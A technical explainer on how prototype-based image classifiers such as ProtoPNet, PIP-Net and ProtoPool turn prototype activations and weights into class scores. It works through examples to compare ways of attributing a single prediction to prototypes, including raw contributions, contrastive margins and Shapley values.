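# Explaining an individual prediction from a prototype model: how the final decision combines several prototypes

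## What is a prototype model, and what does it mean to explain one of its predictions?

A prototype model is a machine-learning model that classifies a new case by comparing it with learned references called prototypes. Each prototype usually corresponds to a real example from the training data, or to part of one. The model measures how closely the new case resembles each prototype and combines these similarities into a score for each possible answer, or class. It then predicts the class with the highest score. Most research on these models concerns images, with tasks such as identifying bird species, car models or findings on medical scans.

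The idea behind prototype models is older than deep learning. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method in medical imaging, traces it to nearest-neighbour classification and to early techniques that represented each class by a few typical vectors. Modern prototype models use a neural network to turn the image into learned features, then compare those features, rather than raw pixels, with the prototypes.

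### One image through ProtoPNet

The standard example is ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and trained to tell apart 200 species of birds.

A picture first passes through the encoder, which consists of the convolutional layers of an ordinary image-recognition network plus two small extra layers. The encoder turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Each list is called a patch, and it loosely describes what the encoder has detected in one region of the picture.

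A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as the list for each patch, so the model can measure the distance between any patch and any prototype. Chen and colleagues gave each species ten prototypes, so the bird model has 2,000 prototypes and makes 98,000 comparisons for every picture.

ProtoPNet then converts each distance d into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

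Here ε is a small constant. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) says that it prevents numerical overflow. Without it, a perfect match would mean dividing by zero. It also limits how high the score can go. If ε is 0.0001, the maximum is about 9.2, for a perfect match. The score then drops steeply, to 4.6 when d² is 0.01 and 0.7 when d² is 1, before flattening towards zero. It is about 0.1 when d² is 10 and 0.01 when d² is 100.

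*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) rewrites the formula to reduce rounding error, which also makes this shape easier to see. Applied to the squared distance, the rewritten formula is log(1/(d² + ε) + 1), which equals the original up to a negligible term. When d² is tiny, the fraction is huge, and small differences in distance change the similarity a lot. When d² is large, the fraction is close to zero, and the similarity is nearly the same whether a patch is far from the prototype or very far. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2023) compared several similarity measures and found that most of the distance-based ones were about equally accurate, but that the most robust measures keep changing at large distances instead of levelling off at zero as this one does.

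Each prototype now has 49 similarity scores, one per patch. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest, which is the prototype's activation. It measures how strongly the prototypical part appears somewhere in the picture. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow gives an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

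The last layer is linear and has a weight for every pairing of a prototype with a class. A class's score is the sum of all prototype activations, each multiplied by its weight for that class. The layer has no constant term, so the score depends only on these activations and weights. A softmax function then turns the class scores into probabilities.

A toy example from Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, shows the middle steps with numbers small enough to check. Its model separates emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes and a grid of four patches. The prototypes have names for the reader's convenience, though a real model doesn't learn any.

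| | Emperor beak | Emperor yellow neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal yellow crests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Patch 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| **Activation (highest value)** | **1** | **3** | **1** | **8** | **2** |

The royal beak matches patch 4, at the bottom right of the picture, with a score of 8. Patch 2 is the best match for both the emperor's neck patch and the royal's crests, since one region can match several prototypes. The linear layer receives only the five activations in the bottom row of the table. From these it computes 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the model predicts a royal penguin.

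Later designs have kept this outline and changed its parts. Several models, including TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet, replace distance with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond $L_2$*). Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that switching the original ProtoPNet to an angular measure makes its training much less sensitive to settings. The switch changes the size of the activations, but the linear layer uses them in the same way.

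### Projection

Training has three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes are trained together, while the weights of the linear layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. Two extra penalties shape the feature space. One grows when a training image has no patch close to any prototype of its own class, and the other grows when its patches come close to prototypes of other classes.

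At the end of this stage, a prototype is a vector of a few hundred learned numbers that need not correspond to any picture, so there may be nothing to display. The second stage, projection (or "push"), replaces each prototype with the encoder's output for the nearest patch among all training images of the prototype's class. Software can then crop that patch from its photograph and display it. Without the replacement, the displayed patch's encoding would differ by an unknown amount from the vector the model uses in its comparisons.

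Overwriting the prototypes could change the model's predictions, but Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much the class scores can change under certain conditions. Their theorem applies if each class has m′ prototypes and projection moves each prototype only a little relative to its distance from the image's nearest patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 expresses how much movement is allowed. The score of the correct class can then fall by at most m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and the score of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. An image that the model classified correctly keeps its prediction if the top class led by at least twice that amount.

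The guarantee covers only confident predictions. With ten prototypes per class, the bound is never below 10 log 2, or about 6.9, so the top class must lead by at least about 14 points for the theorem to apply. The proof also assumes weights of exactly 1 and 0, which a trained model only approximates.

In the third stage, the optimiser adjusts only the weights of the linear layer. The weights between a prototype and classes other than its own start at −0.5, and a penalty pushes them towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

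### Whole cases and parts, owned and shared prototypes

ProtoPNet uses part-prototypes, each of which stands for a region of an image. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier model whose prototypes stand for whole cases. In the paper's main example, the model classifies handwritten digits with 15 prototypes, each representing a complete digit. A second network, the decoder, turns feature vectors back into images so that people can see the prototypes. During training, a penalty keeps every prototype close to at least one real example. Without the penalties that tie prototypes and training examples together, the decoded prototypes no longer look like real images.

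The two models also differ in what they add up. Li and colleagues feed squared distances into the linear layer without first turning them into similarities, so large numbers mean poor matches and the important weights are strongly negative. A picture of a 6 lies far from the prototypes that look like a 0 or a 7, so those classes lose many points. It lies close to the three prototypes that look like a 6, so class 6 loses few. In the paper's worked example, class 6 ends with a probability of 99.99%. An accurate explanation of that prediction has to mention the prototypes the picture does not resemble, because they contribute most to the result. In ProtoPNet, prototypes that match nothing in the picture add almost nothing, because its similarity function flattens out at large distances.

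Chen and colleagues give two reasons for moving from whole cases to parts. First, decoders fail to produce realistic prototype images when the training data are natural photographs, whereas a projected prototype already corresponds to a photograph. Second, parts permit finer comparisons, since a bird's head can match one prototype and its wing another. Le and colleagues add that in medicine, a disease finding often occupies a small part of a scan, so a prototype of the whole scan mixes it with irrelevant background.

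Prototype models differ in whether each prototype belongs to one class. In ProtoPNet, each species has ten prototypes, which come from training images of that species and count mainly towards its score. Li and colleagues do not assign prototypes to classes. One of their prototypes looks like a 2 but has weights of −2.69 for class 2, −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8, so a greater distance from it lowers the scores of all three digits. Some later part-based models deliberately share prototypes between classes. ProtoPool learns one pool of prototypes for all classes, and ProtoTree attaches prototypes to the branches of a decision tree.

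A reader can learn more from the picture alone when a prototype belongs to one class than when classes share it. From "this region looks like a royal penguin's beak", the reader can already tell which species the evidence favors. Both species in the toy model have a black back and a white belly, so when a region matches that shared prototype, the reader also needs the weights as part of the explanation.

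### One prediction or the whole model

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines a local explanation as one that concerns a specific decision, and a global explanation as one that gives insight into the model's general behaviour. Prototype models can be explained in both ways, which makes the two easy to confuse.

The bird model's 2,000 prototype image crops and 400,000 weights describe the whole model and are the same for every picture. Only the activations depend on the picture. Explaining one prediction therefore means saying which prototypes the picture activated, where, and how each one changed the class scores. A gallery of typical royal penguin parts does not do this, because it would look the same for a picture that the model got wrong. In ProtoTree, the full tree is a global explanation, and the path that one image takes through it is a local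 one.

### The claim to be interpretable by design

Many methods explain a classifier post hoc, meaning that a second procedure examines the finished model and produces an explanation, such as a map of the pixels that seem to have mattered. Li and colleagues object that such a procedure can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of the same decision, none of which is the correct reason for it. Prototype models, which the literature calls "interpretable by design", are supposed to avoid this problem because their explanations consist of numbers the model used to reach its answer. Chen and colleagues write that their explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc".

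The loss in accuracy is modest. On cropped bird pictures, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3.5 percentage points of that of the same networks without a prototype layer, and it was higher with two of the six encoders.

The claim is correct about the last steps of the computation, because anyone who has the activations and the weights can redo the sum by hand and get the model's class scores. But it does not apply to the encoder, which is as opaque as any other deep network. The model's output can show that a patch and a prototype are close together in feature space, but not why. Poché and colleagues illustrate this gap with two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the objects were matched by colour when the model relied on shape. Li and colleagues wrote only that their model lets people "partially trace the path of classification".

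Le and colleagues argue that comparing inputs with prototypes does not make a model more interpretable than a plain linear classifier. They think interpretability depends on how developers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them. Such validation is rare. Of the 101 papers they analysed closely, 26 offer explicit explanations by parts or cases, and four test whether those explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes.

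Even when the arithmetic is beyond dispute, there is usually too much of it to show in full. To explain why their model classified one bird as a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues present a score sheet with three prototypes for that species. These three account for 16.9 of the 32.7 points the species received, so nearly half of the score comes from prototypes that the score sheet leaves out.

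Explanations usually show only a few of the most active prototypes. Soria and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the penguin example, criticise this practice because the number shown is an arbitrary setting and the explanation may omit prototypes that mattered. Showing every prototype is not a good alternative. Moffett and colleagues report that people already find these models hard to understand because they have so many prototypes, and Le and colleagues warn that long, redundant explanations overwhelm the user. A complete explanation of the woodpecker prediction would list 2,000 activations. A readable one has to omit most of them, and the model's design does not determine which ones.

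## How much does each prototype add to the decision?

Choosing which of the 2,000 prototypes to show requires a measure of how much each one mattered. The linear layer supplies an obvious candidate. A prototype's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class:

contribution of prototype j to class k = (activation of j) × (weight of j for k)

Because ProtoPNet's last layer has no constant term, the prototypes' contributions to a class add up exactly to its score. If a model has a constant term, the breakdown needs an extra line for the points each class receives regardless of what the picture contains.

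### Where the weights come from

ProtoPNet's starting weights are 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species. A prototype with an activation of 4 therefore adds 4 points to its own species' score and subtracts 2 points from the score of each of the other 199.

Chen and colleagues explain that these weights also shape the encoder. If a patch from a sparrow picture is close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's score falls and the training error rises. Training reduces that error by adjusting the encoder so that the patch and the prototype move apart in feature space.

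In the last stage of training, the optimiser minimises this sum:

average prediction error + λ × (sum of |weight| over all pairs of a prototype and a class other than its own)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because only the last layer's weights change, the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The penalty does not apply to the weight between a prototype and its own class, so the optimiser can set that weight to whatever value makes the predictions most accurate.

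ProtoPNet's activations are always positive, so a contribution has the same sign as its weight. This is not true of every later model. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ProtoViT, which keeps the additive scoring and starts its last layer in much the same way. Each activation is the sum of the cosine similarities for a prototype's K sub-parts, so it ranges from −K to K. A poor match can make the activation negative, and a positive weight then produces a negative contribution.

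### A score sheet with real numbers

Beside their score sheet for the red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues print the same calculation for the red-cockaded woodpecker, a species the model rejected.

| Prototype | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied, head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied, wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied, third prototype | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
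| **Red-bellied, class score** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded, first prototype | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded, second prototype | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded, third prototype | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Red-cockaded, class score** | | | **16.886** |

The red-bellied woodpecker wins by 15.85 points. The six printed contributions account for 9.97 of those points, and the other 5.88 come from products not printed on the sheet.

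Some of those missing products may involve prototypes that are on the sheet, because the sheet counts each prototype only toward its own species. For example, it omits the weight between the red-bellied head prototype and the red-cockaded class. If fitting drove that weight to zero, the omission doesn't matter. If not, the head prototype also changed the red-cockaded score, and a reader can't tell whether it raised or lowered it.

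All six weights lie between 1.04 and 1.18, so sorting these prototypes by activation gives the same order as sorting them by contribution. The two orders can differ in other cases because a large weight can lift a weak match above a strong one, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. In PIP-Net, a later part-prototype model, they report average weights of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. An equally good match adds, on average, about 1.6 times as many points to the blue jay's score as to the green jay's.

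Their objection is serious for explanations that list only similarities. Contributions partly address it because they include the weight. But Saralajew and colleagues also complain that unconstrained weights lead to scores with no upper limit, so it is unclear what a high score or a high weight means. Multiplying the score by the weight does not make either clearer.

### Ranking by contribution in a 2026 model

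Narayanan and Bergen (2026) rank prototypes by this product in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, which adapts ProtoPNet to climate and satellite data. Such data come in separate channels, each holding one quantity, such as wind speed at a certain altitude. Each prototype belongs to one channel. In two of their three tasks, the model also multiplies each similarity by a learned map of where in the grid a match is relevant.

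The last layer has no constant term. Its weights start at random values because the authors expected some channels to matter more than others, and a sparsity penalty then shrinks these weights. To explain a prediction, they multiply each prototype's highest similarity by its weight for the predicted class and rank the prototypes by this product.

They first tested this on artificial pictures for which they knew the right explanation. Each picture has three channels, each containing a handwritten digit. The digit in the first channel is irrelevant. If the other two digits are on the right, the correct label is the even digit in channel 2, and if they are on the left, it is the odd digit in channel 3. One test picture contained an 8, a 2 and a 5, with the 2 and 5 on the right, so its label was 2. Of the model's 150 prototypes, the three with the largest contributions were all 2s from channel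 2, which matches the labelling rule. The largest contribution was 3.890, and those from the other channels were negligible.

In the climate task, the model identifies the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of tropical storms that travels east from the Indian Ocean. For a day in phase 3, the largest contribution (2.213) came from a pattern of outgoing heat radiation over the Indian Ocean, and the second largest (0.767) from a pattern of high-altitude wind. The wind prototype came from a training day in phase 4 but counted in favour of phase 3, because a prototype's weight determines which class it supports, whatever the label on its source picture. No rule was available to check this explanation against, and the model predicts the correct phase only 55% of the time, slightly more often than an ordinary network with the same encoder.

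The paper also shows how easily activation and contribution get mixed up. For a satellite picture of a river, the text gives the top prototype a score of 1.009, while the figure caption gives 1.099 and calls it a similarity. In the digit example, the chart of all 150 contributions uses a logarithmic axis with a floor at one millionth. The axis can't show negative numbers, so a prototype that counted against the label 2 would look the same as one that did nothing.

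### Activation and contribution in the penguin example

The penguin model of Soria and colleagues is small enough to write out in full, including its linear layer's two weights for each prototype.

| Prototype | Activation | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Adds to emperor | Adds to royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
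| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| **Class score** | | | | **47** | **115** |

If an explanation of "royal penguin" showed only the two most activated prototypes, it would show the royal beak and the emperor's neck patch. The neck patch adds nothing to the royal score. The yellow crests add 30 points but would be left out because they rank third by activation.

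Ranking the prototypes by their contribution to the royal score corrects the order to beak, crests, then black back and white belly. A reader cannot tell from this ranking how many prototypes they need to see before the prediction is certain.

The corrected list still explains the decision oddly. It presents the black back and white belly as a reason for "royal", although that prototype added more to the emperor's score than to the royal's. It also leaves out the neck patch, which supplied most of the emperor's score.

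### Why royal and not emperor?

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation in the social sciences, borrows two terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not happen. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the answer is that she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

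Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, apply the idea to the last layer of a classifier. They subtract the foil's weights from the fact's weights. The model prefers the fact exactly when the layer's input, multiplied by this difference and summed, gives a positive number. Anything in the input that supports both classes equally drops out of the sum. For a prototype model, the same subtraction gives the margin contribution:

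margin contribution = activation × (weight for the predicted class − weight for the rival class)

For royal against emperor, the five weight differences are −10, −10, −2, +10 and +15. Multiplying these by the activations gives margin contributions of −10, −30, −2, +80 and +30. They add up to 68, the gap between 115 and 47.

The black back and white belly now count slightly against the royal penguin, because they added 5 points to its score but 7 to the emperor's. The neck patch, which was missing from the list of contributions to the royal score, is the strongest evidence against the royal penguin, and it completely offsets the contribution of the crests.

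Margin contributions also translate into changes in the odds. After the softmax, the odds of royal against emperor equal e raised to the power of the margin, so each extra point of margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whichever prototype it comes from.

How much a prototype adds can depend heavily on which alternative the chosen answer is compared with. Jacovi and colleagues studied a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. The researchers removed the information about shared words from the model's internal representation and compared "follows" with each alternative before and after. Of the probability divided between "follows" and "neither", the share for "follows" fell by 0.433. When the comparison was with "contradicts", its share fell by only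 0.006. Shared words were therefore a strong reason for the model to choose "follows" over "neither", but almost no reason to choose it over "contradicts".

### The same prediction with different contributions

Another problem with contributions to a single class is that they can differ between two models that make identical predictions for identical reasons.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show this with a linear classifier. Adding the same number to an input's weight for every class changes the input's contribution to each class, but it raises all the class scores by the same amount. The probabilities stay the same because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

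In the penguin model, adding 20 to both weights of the emperor's neck patch raises them to 30 for emperor and 20 for royal. With an activation of 3, the patch contributes 90 points to emperor and 60 to royal. The scores become 107 and 175, which are still 68 points apart, and the model gives the same answer with the same probability as before for every possible picture. But a list of contributions to the royal score would now rank an emperor's neck patch as the second-best reason for "royal penguin", even though the patch's margin contribution is still −30.

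The same argument changes how one should read ProtoPNet's negative weights. Adding 0.5 to all of a prototype's starting weights turns 1 and −0.5 into 1.5 and 0, which removes the negative weights without changing any probability. With either set of weights, a prototype with activation a adds 1.5a to the margin of its own class over any rival and doesn't affect the margin between two other classes. But only a breakdown with the original weights would contain many statements like "it is not a sparrow because it looks like a woodpecker", since the new weights produce no negative contributions.

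The penalty in the last training stage provides a convention for choosing among sets of weights that give the same probabilities. Among these sets, the penalty is smallest when the median of each prototype's weights for the other classes is zero. If the optimiser reaches the minimum, a prototype's contribution to its own class measures the advantage it gives that class over a typical other class. The 7.669 points for the woodpecker's head are therefore best read as a lead over a typical species in the data. This may differ from the lead over the red-cockaded woodpecker, the rival that a birdwatcher would probably ask about.

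Some models give only one score for each yes-or-no question, such as whether an image shows pneumonia. Wang and Wang note that the ordinary contribution is enough for these models, because a single score in a sigmoid function has the same role as the difference between two scores in a softmax.

### Choosing a rival among many classes

With 200 species, the predicted class has 199 rivals, and Wang and Wang compare three ways of accounting for them. The first averages the weights over all the rivals, the second uses only the highest-scoring rival, and the third takes an average in which each rival counts in proportion to its softmax probability, computed over the rivals alone. In the third method, if only two rivals score high enough to matter and one scores 3 points above the other, they count for about 95% and 5% of the average.

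The plain average changes little when there are many classes, because the close rival is averaged with many unlikely species. Using only the top rival answers a clear question but ignores a third candidate that may be almost as close. The weighted average takes every serious candidate into account, but its foil is a blend of species, which is harder to put into words than "red-bellied and not red-cockaded".

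Tests on images suggest that comparing a class with a named rival makes a practical difference. Wang and Wang tested heat maps for an ordinary image classifier. In one example, the image showed a black-footed albatross, but the classifier gave a higher probability to northern fulmar. They blurred the regions that the map marked as evidence against "albatross", which should have raised the probability of that class. It fell when they used a standard map for one class, but rose from 0.221 to 0.835 when they used a contrastive map, which compares the two classes.

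Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code, using bird pictures on which the classifier was undecided. On average, the second-ranked species received 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. When they blurred everything except the regions marked as favouring the second species, its share rose to 46.1% with standard maps and 75.9% with contrastive ones. The main result held, although they found an erroneous equation in the original paper and could not make their heat maps look like the published ones.

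The flaw both studies found lies in explaining one output of a linear last layer by itself. Neither study used a prototype model, but prototype models such as ProtoPNet have the same kind of last layer.

### Evidence against the predicted class

Researchers disagree about whether negative weights belong in a prototype model. ProtoPNet penalises them and PIP-Net forbids them. Forbidding them does not remove counter-evidence. For example, the penguin model has no negative weights, but three of its five prototypes still shift the decision towards emperor by a combined 42 points.

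Saralajew and colleagues point out that "negative reasoning" has two meanings in this literature. In ProtoPNet, it means that the presence of a prototype lowers a score. In Classification-by-Components, an earlier model that Saralajew worked on, it means that the absence of a feature counts as evidence. A birdwatcher who says "it has no crest, so it isn't a royal penguin" is reasoning in the second way.

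ProtoPNet's contributions cannot show the absence of a feature as a reason for the decision, because a prototype that matches nothing adds almost nothing to the score. Absence appears in a breakdown only if one compares the activation with a baseline other than zero.

### Compared with what?

Multiplying a prototype's activation by its weight measures its contribution relative to a picture on which the prototype scores zero, but real pictures rarely score that low. The red-cockaded prototypes scored about 2 on a bird of another species, so an activation of 2 may be very weak evidence that a bird is red-cockaded.

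The usual alternative is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here, the inputs are the players. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. An input's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one.

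Five prototypes can come in 120 different orders, but a linear layer makes the calculation short. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof. If the inputs are independent, revealing one of them moves the expected output of a linear model by its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The step is the same whatever one already knows about the other inputs, so averaging over the orders changes nothing:

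Shapley value = weight × (activation − average activation)

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, gives the same formula but uses the model's constant term as the starting value. The terms then add up to the prediction only if the weighted averages sum to zero. The correct starting value is the average prediction.

Suppose each of the five penguin prototypes has an average activation of 2 over a reference set of pictures. The average margin is then 2 × (−10 − 10 − 2 + 10 + 15) = 6 points in favour of royal. The table compares the resulting Shapley values with the two earlier versions and shows what each one measures.

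| Prototype | What did it add to the royal score? | Why royal and not emperor? | Why does royal lead emperor by more than on an average picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| Black back, white belly | +5 | −2 | +2 |
| Royal beak | +80 | +80 | +60 |
| Royal yellow crests | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Starting value | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **115** | **68** | **68** |

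The emperor beak now adds 10 points to "royal" instead of counting against it, because its activation of 1 is below average, meaning the picture shows less of an emperor's beak than usual. The crests' contribution drops from 30 points to none because a crest activation of 2 is average. The model and the picture are the same in all three columns.

The choice of reference set affects the scores as much as the formula does. If the set contained only royal penguins, with an average crest activation of 6, the crests would score 15 × (2 − 6) = −60. The score would be negative because this bird's crests are fainter than the average royal penguin's, even though faint crests are weak evidence for "royal" among penguins in general. The breakdown therefore means little unless readers are told which pictures were used to calculate the averages.

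The choice of baseline can affect whether a prototype counts for or against a class, but not how much its contribution to the margin between two classes differs from one picture to another. Changing the baseline shifts each prototype's term by the weight difference times the average activation, which is the same for every picture. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which also adds up evidence. With two classes, the classifier's ordinary contributions and its Shapley values differ by a fixed shift, so the distances between cases are identical under both. In the penguin model, if a second picture has a neck-patch activation of 5 instead of 3, that prototype moves the margin 20 points further towards emperor under either baseline.

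### When activations rise and fall together

The short formula assumes independent inputs, but prototype activations are not independent. The head and wing of one species tend to appear in the same picture, and a single patch can match several prototypes.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes two ways of handling this in a linear model. The interventional method fills in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, so it gives the short formula even when the inputs depend on each other. The observational method fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. If two activations were perfectly correlated, the observational method would divide their joint credit equally, even if one of them had a weight of zero.

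That can be useful to someone studying the birds, because a wing pattern carries information about the head. But it is misleading in a breakdown of what the model computed, because it gives credit to a prototype that the final layer did not use. The interventional version is better for such a breakdown, and it needs only the weights and a list of averages.

### Why shares of a probability do not add up

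A prototype's percentage contribution depends on which total it is divided by. The royal beak supplied 80 of the royal penguin's 115 points, or 70%. Those 80 points are also 118% of the 68-point margin, and the counter-evidence brings the total back down to 100%. Neither percentage is a share of the probability.

The softmax is nonlinear, so equal increases in the margin produce unequal increases in probability. Suppose two classes start level, and two prototypes each add 2 points to the margin in favor of one class. The first prototype raises that class's probability from 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The second raises it from 88% to 98%, a gain of 10. Counting the prototypes in the opposite order would swap these gains, so each one's share of the probability would depend on the order, even though both add the same amount to the margin.

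The order in which the prototypes are added doesn't matter when their contributions are measured in odds. Adding a prototype's points multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which is about 7.4 for each prototype here. The odds go from 1 to 7.4 with the first prototype and to 55 with the second.

Measuring how sensitive the probability is to small changes in each activation doesn't give valid shares either. With two classes, multiplying each activation by the rate at which the probability responds to it gives the margin contribution times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. The contributions keep their relative sizes, but their total shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Wang and Wang complain that popular explanation software often silently applies methods designed for the probability to the class score.

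Shapley values for the probability do add up, because they are averaged over all the orders in which the prototypes can be added. In the example above, each prototype would receive 24 percentage points. But these values measure something different from Shapley values for the log-odds. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) works out Shapley values for the log-odds, the probability and the yes-or-no decision of the same simple model. Learning the value of one input shifts the expected log-odds and also reduces the uncertainty about them. The reduced uncertainty has no further effect on the expected log-odds, but it changes the expected probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is not straight. An input can therefore gain or lose credit for the probability just by reducing uncertainty.

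In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) object to calculating Shapley values separately for each class probability when there are more than two classes. The probabilities must sum to 1, so only their relative sizes carry information. They instead use logarithms of ratios between probabilities. Contributions add up on this scale, and one input can move two classes apart while leaving the relative standing of a third unchanged.

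In ProtoPNet, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is the difference between the two class scores, so margin contributions already add up in the way that Noé and colleagues require. Describing one prototype's effect on all the class probabilities takes one number fewer than there are classes. The penguin model has two classes, so it needs one number per prototype, while the bird model has 200 and needs 199. Anyone who reports only one of those 199 numbers has to say which rival class it refers to.

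## What is a contribution when prototypes are not simply added up?

The contributions and margins calculated so far assume a last layer that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. Some prototype models keep that layer but change the numbers that go into it. Others replace it with a decision tree, a comparison of distances or an average. In those models, there can be several reasonable measures of a prototype's contribution, and some of them do not add up to the output.

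### Points that can only be positive

PIP-Net (2023) is similar to ProtoPNet. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues describe PIP-Net as a scoring sheet on which the parts found in a picture add points to classes.

In PIP-Net, each position in a patch's list of numbers stands for one prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. A softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1, so a patch that belongs 80% to one prototype has only 20% left for all the others. In the penguin picture, patch 2 was the best match for both the neck patch and the crests, but in PIP-Net these two prototypes would have to share it. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) call this constraint a conservation of probability mass in *Beyond L2*. A prototype's activation, or "presence score", is its largest share in any patch, so it lies between 0 and 1.

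Training pushes these scores towards 0 or 1. The encoder processes two altered copies of the same photograph, and the penalty for each pair of corresponding patches is the negative logarithm of the dot product of their shares. It is zero only if both patches belong entirely to the same prototype.

A class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. In an illustration by Nauta and colleagues, six prototypes have presence scores of 0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 1. If a class has a weight of 10 for the first prototype, 5 for the fifth and 0 for the rest, its score is 9 + 4 = 13. The sixth prototype is fully present but adds nothing to this score because its weight is 0.

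On bird pictures, the version with the more accurate encoder uses about ten prototypes per prediction, counting those with a presence score above 0.1. About four of them give points to the predicted species. The other six or so support only other species, so a breakdown of the predicted species' score leaves out most of the prototypes the model found.

PIP-Net applies no softmax to its class scores after training, so their absolute size matters, whereas in ProtoPNet only the differences between class scores affect the probabilities. If a picture contains no familiar parts, every class in PIP-Net scores close to zero and the model can abstain.

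Nauta and colleagues tested this with a model trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog. They set a minimum score for each class so that the model accepted 95% of pet pictures. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. A single minimum for all classes would be hard to justify, because some classes have much larger weights than others.

PIP-Net's points also don't translate into odds the way ProtoPNet's do. During training, the model replaces a class's total s with log(s² + 1) before applying a softmax, which discourages overconfidence and removes unnecessary weights. If two classes have 13 and 5 points, the odds between them are (13² + 1) / (5² + 1), or about 6.5 to 1. Under ProtoPNet's rule, the same 8-point lead would mean odds of almost 3,000 to 1. PIP-Net drops the logarithm after training, which doesn't change the ranking of the classes, but the points it reports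 are amounts of evidence with no fixed meaning as probabilities.

### Shared prototypes and matches that count against themselves

ProtoPool also adds up weighted activations, but it lets classes share prototypes and calculates the activations differently. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives 200 bird species a common pool of 202 prototypes. Each species has ten slots, and training determines which prototype fills each one. At first, every prototype is equally likely to fill a slot. By the end, one prototype has a probability close to 1, and ProtoPool rounds it to 1 and the others to 0. A penalty makes it less likely that the same prototype fills two of a species' slots.

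A prototype's contribution to a species is its activation times the weight of the slot it fills. If several species share the prototype, it contributes to all of them. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, for example, share four prototypes for yellow feathers, and each has three of its own for the head and wings. If the slots have equal weights, as they do at the start of training, the shared prototypes add the same number of points to both species, so they don't change the margin between them. Some prototypes serve many more classes, such as one for a convex tailgate that nine car models share.

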